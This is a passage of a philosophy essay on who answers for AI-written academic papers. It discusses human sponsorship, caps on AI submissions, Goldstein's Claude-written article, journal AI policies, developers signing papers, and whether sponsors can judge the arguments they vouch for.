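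## Can a human sponsor carry the stake?

A chatbot loses nothing by admitting a mistake, but a human sponsor might. A sponsor is a named person who presents an AI-generated argument to others and agrees to answer for it. If the argument misreports McKenna or depends on a bad premise, critics can write to the sponsor, who has a reputation to protect.

### The Sponsorship Model

Eva and colleagues propose a Sponsorship Model, under which a journal considers an AI-written paper only if a person or committee submits it and vouches for it. They imagine two logicians, Laura and Bill, who think their field has neglected a problem. Laura and Bill have an AI survey a large literature and organise it in a new way. They then read the manuscript, check the citations and do everything else they would do with a paper of their own. If they think the result is excellent, they send it to a journal as an AI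 submission, and editors and referees review it as usual.

Laura and Bill vouch for the paper's quality, which doesn't require them to believe its conclusion. A compatibilist could sponsor an AI's case against compatibilism if she thought it deserved an answer, but she would have to deal with the objections to it. Robert Pennock's *AI and Responsible Authorship* similarly describes scientific authorship as less a matter of writing a paper than of authorising it as a fair account of the evidence.

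Habgood-Coote divides authorship into four roles, and the sponsor fills that of guarantor, who answers for the paper. Eva and colleagues suggest a byline such as "Bard via Laura and Bill" (Bard was an early Google chatbot), and they would accept a lesser title than author for the AI, such as "generator" or even "guarantor". "Guarantor" seems a mistake, because the AI can't answer for the paper.

If the paper turns out to be bad, the sponsor and the editors share the blame. Eva and colleagues would put most of it on the sponsor, who chose to submit the paper. The editors chose to publish it, but nobody can expect them or their referees to catch every source an AI might misreport, invent or plagiarise. The journal could retract the paper or publish a correction, as it does now.

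Readers of a sponsored paper would know that an AI wrote it and who is accountable for it. Under Article 50's editorial exception, they may learn only who is accountable. Eva and colleagues suggest that journals could hide a paper's AI origin from referees who would otherwise refuse to review it. But a referee who knew that an AI wrote the paper might check its quotations more carefully.

### What a cap would do

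Eva and colleagues strongly recommend limiting the number of AI submissions, and suggest four possible rules:

- A journal reviews only a fixed number of AI submissions a year.
- A philosopher can sponsor only one AI submission a year.
- Each AI submission needs at least three sponsors.
- Anyone who sponsors an AI paper at a journal can't submit her own work there for a year.

Suppose 6,000 philosophers can act as sponsors. If each can sponsor one paper a year and every paper needs three sponsors, journals will receive at most 2,000 sponsored papers a year. If two referees spend five hours each on every paper, refereeing will take at most 20,000 hours, or three hours and 20 minutes per philosopher. With only one sponsor per paper, the maximum would be 6,000 papers and ten hours of refereeing per philosopher.

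The limits matter most for people who submit many manuscripts. If 60 of the 6,000 each sent out three a week, like some of the authors Schuklenk describes, they would submit 9,360 a year. Under the two limits, they could sponsor 20. But journals would need a shared register to enforce a limit of one sponsorship a year, because no single journal would know what a sponsor had sent elsewhere. The limits also wouldn't affect authors who hide their use of AI, and He and Bu's figures suggest that most authors who use AI hide it.

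A cap need not prevent dissent. In the 2020 survey, 4.6% of those who answered favoured modal realism, Lewis's view that possible worlds are concrete. If the same share of the 6,000 do, those 276 people could sponsor 92 papers a year in its defence. Finding sponsors would be harder for a thesis that nobody holds yet. Lewis could put forward modal realism on his own, but an AI with the same idea would have needed three philosophers willing to face other people's incredulity. They wouldn't have had to believe it, but they would have had to choose it over every other AI paper they might have sponsored that year.

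Barring sponsors from submitting their own work to the same journal for a year works more like a fixed loss. In the earlier model of reputation, with a gain of 10 and a loss of 5, the threshold for publishing was 1/3. If philosophers also lose 2 by sponsoring a paper, whatever happens, the threshold rises to (5 + 2)/(10 + 5), or 7/15. This fixed loss partly replaces the months it used to take to write a paper.

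### Goldstein and Claude

In the summer of 2026, *Philosophy & Public Affairs* tried something close to sponsorship when it knowingly published an article that Claude had mostly written. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article — On Purpose*, Simon Goldstein, an associate professor at the University of Hong Kong, explained that he had supplied the thesis, focused the topic, developed some of the arguments, edited some of the prose, corrected some errors and approved the drafts. Claude did the rest. He compared himself to a heavy-handed supervisor writing with a PhD student, as happens in some fields.

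The article lists Goldstein as its only author and mentions Claude in the acknowledgements. Svensson (2026), in *Borde filosofer använda mer AI?*, an opinion piece for a Swedish philosophy magazine, adds that Goldstein included a report on how he and Claude had worked. The journal's editor-in-chief, Jason Brennan, explained in an email that Claude was not a co-author because Wiley, the publisher, doesn't allow AI systems to be authors. The byline therefore reflects the publisher's rule and is weak evidence of who did the work.

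Goldstein's account appeared on Daily Nous on 13 August and had drawn more than 340 comments by late September. He had written that his goal was to discover new, important truths, and that using AI well would increase the number discovered. Some commenters agreed that philosophers seeking truth should use whatever helps them find it. Others were furious, and several critics called the article wordy and clumsy, though Svensson points out that philosophy has long had this problem. Brennan thought it reasonable to ask whether such cases need more prominent disclosure. *Philosophically speaking* (Linacre, 2026) reports that Brennan expected the comments might inform whatever policy the journal adopted.

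Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content* reports that the journal will no longer publish AI-authored work. The policy came 11 days after Goldstein's post.

Goldstein had done more than the Sponsorship Model requires. He shaped and checked the argument, told the editors what he had done, and published the article under his own name, so critics knew whom to address. When the journal explained the ban, it did not cite a lack of accountability.

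### The credentialing objection

Seth Lazar, one of the journal's associate editors, shared the text of the new policy. It says that journals have at least two functions: spreading new knowledge, and identifying and credentialing talented researchers. It adds that there are many other ways to share knowledge but few other ways to credential researchers. The talent in question is what people can do on their own or with other researchers, not what they can do with an AI.

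A sponsor can't remove this objection. Even if Goldstein answered every critic, a hiring committee couldn't tell from the article how well he writes or argues without Claude.

Eva and colleagues anticipated the problem. Bob, their sleepwriting philosopher, competes with Maria for a job. Their CVs are equally good except that Bob's research record, all of it written in his sleep, is slightly better. Eva and colleagues think this is a problem for the hiring committee, because editors don't accept or reject an undergraduate's paper based on what it would do for her career and shouldn't treat Bob's differently. Eva and colleagues also think a world in which nobody needed a job would still have something like journals, so credentialing can't be what journals are mainly for.

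That may be right about the main purpose of journals, but it doesn't show that a journal should ignore its effect on careers while people need jobs. If a good AI paper can reach readers another way, a journal that refuses it does little harm to knowledge and stays useful to hiring committees. The argument is weaker if few philosophers read papers that no journal has reviewed.

Credentialing is also connected to accountability. In Goldman's account, a layperson uses an expert's record to decide how far to trust her. If half of a philosopher's publications are mostly Claude's work, her record is weaker evidence of her own judgement. A reputation built on that record is also worth less, so she has less to lose. Unlike a line in the acknowledgements, a byline such as "Claude via Goldstein" would separate the two kinds of work on a CV, but Wiley's rule prevents it.

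The ban mainly affects people who are open about using AI. Svensson notes that readers know Claude wrote Goldstein's article, while they don't know who or what wrote much of what they read now. An author who worked the same way today could submit to the journal only by concealing the AI's role.

Lazar has since helped to start *Oxford Studies in Philosophy of AI and Computing*, an annual volume with a conference. In an announcement quoted by Weinberg (2026) in *New*, he says the series is based on the view that philosophical progress is more than accumulating true claims. Goldstein's stated goal was to find such claims. The conference may help with answerability, because speakers have to answer questions in person, without time to have a chatbot draft their replies.

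### Who answers under other rules

Few publishers now allow an AI to be an author. Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary*, recall that some researchers credited ChatGPT as an author in its early days. Guidelines such as those of the Committee on Publication Ethics, an advisory body for journals, ended this practice in 2023. The usual reason for excluding AI authors is that an AI can't take responsibility, so a person has to.

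The rules differ on what taking responsibility involves. The journal *Ethics* adopted a policy in December 2025, and Daily Nous reprints it in *Ethics Announces AI Policy*. The *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* followed in October 2026 with a policy that describes philosophy as conducted "by persons, for persons" (BJPS 2026). *Pitt HPS's AI Policy* (Weinberg 2026) contains a draft policy for graduate students in history and philosophy of science at the University of Pittsburgh.

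| Rule | What the person answers for | May an AI write the text? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ethics* | Assertions, arguments, and sources cited or left out | Yes, if the author discloses it, but editors prefer original work | Possibly a ban on submitting or reviewing |
| *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* | Everything in the manuscript | Strongly discouraged, and the more AI text, the likelier a desk rejection | Possible retraction if the author didn't declare it |
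| Pittsburgh draft | Everything in the work | Not in required papers or the dissertation | An academic integrity violation |

The philosophy department at the University at Albany has a similar rule for theses. Its students are responsible for their own words and may use AI only for small edits, no larger than a sentence (Weinberg 2026, *Albany Philosophy's AI Policy*).

The Pittsburgh draft is unusual in requiring students to understand what they submit. They must know what they are using an AI to do and why they can rely on its output. A student who uses AI-written code, for example, has to be able to read it. If she blames the AI for a failing, the department treats that as an aggravating factor rather than an excuse. She also can't cite an AI as evidence of the scholarly consensus. This rule is useful for dissenters, because someone who gets the majority view wrong may end up arguing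 against a position nobody holds.

In the comments on the *Ethics* policy, Martin Peterson raised the hard case of a philosopher whose argument is too complex for any human to grasp in full, and who relies on an AI to check that it is valid and lists the AI as a co-author. Douglas Portmore, the journal's editor-in-chief, confirmed that *Ethics* would not accept the AI as a co-author. The Pittsburgh draft suggests a better test. A student who used Lean to check the argument might not follow every step, but she could understand what Lean does and why its results are reliable. She wouldn't have that understanding of a chatbot that assured her the argument works.

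The rules also differ on ideas that come up in conversation. Suppose a chatbot gives a student an objection to Pereboom, and she later writes it up in her own words. Under the *Ethics* rule, she should add a note saying that she first learned of the objection from the chatbot, and she might also have to find the person who originally made it. Under the Pittsburgh draft, she normally needn't mention a conversation like one she might have had with a fellow student. Under both rules, she has to defend the objection if somebody attacks it.

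### How much must a sponsor contribute?

*Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* (Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock, 2026) says that people who use AI agents must supervise them carefully, disclose what the agents did, and answer questions about the work afterwards. The paper compares an AI to a three-year-old who breaks a plate in a shop. The child caused the damage, but the parent is to blame because the parent had a duty to watch the child.

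This approach leads to what Resnik and colleagues call the "no eligible authors" problem. If an AI does almost everything and a person just reads the paper, the AI can't be an author because it can't take responsibility, and the person hasn't done enough to be one. They argue that people should be substantially involved from the start. People who weren't might still add something of value, such as auditing the analysis or proposing another interpretation.

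Eva and colleagues ask less of a sponsor. In one of their examples, a philosopher playing around with an AI asks it for a paper on Aristotle's metaphysics, sees that the result is insightful and sends it to a journal. She would qualify as a sponsor after checking the paper, but Resnik and colleagues would probably want her to do more. Goldstein would probably meet both standards.

More involvement would help a sponsor answer critics. Someone who has tried three versions of a premise knows why two of them failed and can say so when a critic suggests going back to one. The philosopher with the Aristotle paper would have to work this out from the text or ask the AI, whose account of why it chose the premise might be wrong. But people are often bad at seeing faults in arguments they helped to make, and a sponsor who had no part in the writing may judge the argument more impartially.

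### When the company signs

The developer is another possible sponsor, and developers have begun putting their names on mathematics papers. According to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026), OpenAI signs papers as a company, while Anthropic lists Claude as the author. Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans.

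Each convention gives a critic a different party to address. If OpenAI is the author, the company has put its reputation behind the result, though a reader may not know which employee can explain a step. If Claude is the author, the credit goes to a product name that covers many versions, and in practice a critic has to write to Anthropic. If only humans can receive credit, someone must have done enough to earn it, which brings back the problem of having no eligible authors.

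In mathematics this may not matter much. Readers can check many of the results with Lean, and when they can't, a mistake is still definite once somebody finds it. Nobody had to debate whether the sign error that led to the retraction of three of OpenAI's papers was an error. But an objection to a premise about Plum may stay in dispute for decades, and the company would need people who could defend the premise and had the authority to give it up.

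A company could hire philosophers to do that, but it would have interests that most philosophers lack. If it sponsored an argument that AI systems can't be wronged, for example, readers would reasonably ask whether it would have sponsored the opposite conclusion, which could cost it a great deal of money. Goldman's layperson is supposed to look for this sort of interest. As Löhr's doubts about the proxy view suggest, companies have also so far not accepted responsibility for most of what their chatbots assert.

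Caps would be awkward for companies too. OpenAI released 722 papers on one day in October. If each paper had needed three human sponsors, and each person could sponsor only one paper, the company would have needed 2,166 people.

A developer might more plausibly answer for part of what its chatbots write. It could promise that they report published work accurately, and publicly correct their errors, without taking a position on free will. A student misled about what McKenna wrote would then have a legitimate complaint against the company, but she would still have nobody to question about whether Plum is innocent.

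### Can the sponsor judge the argument?

A sponsor's reputation improves the papers that reach a journal only if she can tell good ones from bad. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 drafts, of which 30 are good. A capable sponsor approves 80% of the good drafts and 10% of the bad ones, while a sponsor from the wrong field approves half of each.

| Who has to approve | Good drafts approved | Bad drafts approved | Share that are good |
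|---|---|---|---|
| One capable sponsor | 24 | 97 | 20% |
| Three capable sponsors, judging independently | 15 | 1 | 94% |
| Three capable sponsors, two of whom follow the other | 24 | 97 | 20% |
| One sponsor from the wrong field | 15 | 485 | 3% |
| Three sponsors from the wrong field | 4 | 121 | 3% |

Three independent judgements make a very large difference, but they also exclude nearly half of the good papers. Real sponsors would be less independent, since they would probably know one another and tend to find the same arguments persuasive. Sponsors from the wrong field reduce the number of papers without improving their quality, however much they have to lose.

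Requiring three sponsors could make each of them less careful. If the three share a loss of 5 but each gets the full gain of 10 for having the paper on a CV, the threshold falls from 1/3 to (5/3)/(10 + 5/3), or 1/7. This supports the suggestion by Eva and colleagues that the credit for sponsoring may need tempering. Dividing the gain by three as well would restore the threshold to 1/3.

Capable sponsors can also stop paying attention. *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values*, a paper on AI agents in science, cites recent self-driving car accidents as examples of people becoming complacent when they supervise a machine that usually works. A sponsor who has found nothing wrong in nine papers may only skim the tenth. Schwitzgebel's doubts about passive approval apply even if the sponsor reads every word. A commenter at Daily Nous calls the result of such approval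 a "nodded-through" paper.

Journals could look for signs of this. The *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* asks for the exact wording of the prompts when authors make complex use of AI, which would show whether a sponsor had ever challenged the AI or only asked it for a paper. An editor could also call the sponsor, raise an objection and ask for an immediate reply. Half-hour calls about 2,000 papers a year would take 1,000 hours, a twentieth of the time needed to referee them. Some good philosophers need time to answer objections, so the call should test whether the sponsor understands the paper, not how fast she can defend it.

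### Blame without control

A person can take the blame for something she had little power to prevent. *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values* lists among the conditions for responsibility control over the outcome, a duty concerning it, and the capacity to be held responsible. A sponsor has the capacity, and she takes on the duty when she vouches for an AI's paper. Her control is harder to assess, because she can refuse to submit the paper but can't always see what is wrong with it.

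This is a serious worry in laboratory science. Resnik and colleagues accept that researchers may not know every decision an AI agent made, but still hold them responsible for the results. The Hastings Center's news item *AI Agents Are Transforming Science Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags* suggests remedies that include new jobs for specialists in validating AI work. Less is hidden in a philosophy paper, because the premises and reasoning should all be on the page and the sponsor can look up the sources. A specialist could help her check quotations, but she would still have to defend the premises herself.

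Weinberg (2026), in *What May Artificial Intelligence Do for Writers?*, quotes Kyle van Oosterum, a philosopher at the University of Southampton, who compares an AI to a human assistant. In his view, the author remains responsible for the final output, just as she can't blame an assistant for a published error. That seems fair when she chose to use the assistant and had time to check the work, but less so if a head of department tells a junior lecturer to sponsor ten AI papers by Friday. The lecturer would have the most to lose and be the least able to refuse, so a journal that adopted sponsorship should ask whether its sponsors had volunteered.

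Sponsorship also depends on readers knowing the sponsor. In a comment on *A public choice analysis of the new AI policy* (Delon 2026), which criticizes the *Ethics* policy, a reader objects that a pledge carries weight only when it comes from someone you know. The reader argues that peer review exists to admit strangers on the merit of their work, and that asking for pledges shuts them out again. Delon agrees that disclosure rules may strengthen the hierarchy of prestige, because people who distrust AI will assume that famous scholars don't use it.

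An unknown sponsor has something to lose, perhaps more than a famous one, since a single bad paper could end her career before it starts. But an editor can't easily tell whether she is a careful young philosopher or someone who will never submit anything again. If editors accepted only established sponsors, AI dissent would reach the journals through people who had mostly benefited from the existing consensus. Editors could let a new philosopher sponsor one paper and judge her by how she handled the objections to it, which would give her a way to build a record.

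### Conversations without a sponsor

No sponsor reads the conversation when a chatbot tells a student that nobody deserves blame. Suppose a million people a week ask chatbots about free will. If each of the 6,000 philosophers checked ten conversations a week, they would cover 6% of them, mostly after the students had read the answers.

Philosophers could instead sponsor an argument in advance. For example, Pereboom might approve a written version of the four cases, and a chatbot could show it with his name and a way to send him objections. This would work for the version he approved. But when the student asked whether the argument also applied to her brother, who had stolen from her, the chatbot would have to write its own answer, and Pereboom would not have agreed to answer for that.

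The student can become a sponsor herself by presenting the argument in a seminar as a reason to give up blame. The others will expect her to defend it, and she may discover that she can't. But if she only stops blaming her brother, nobody will ask her why.
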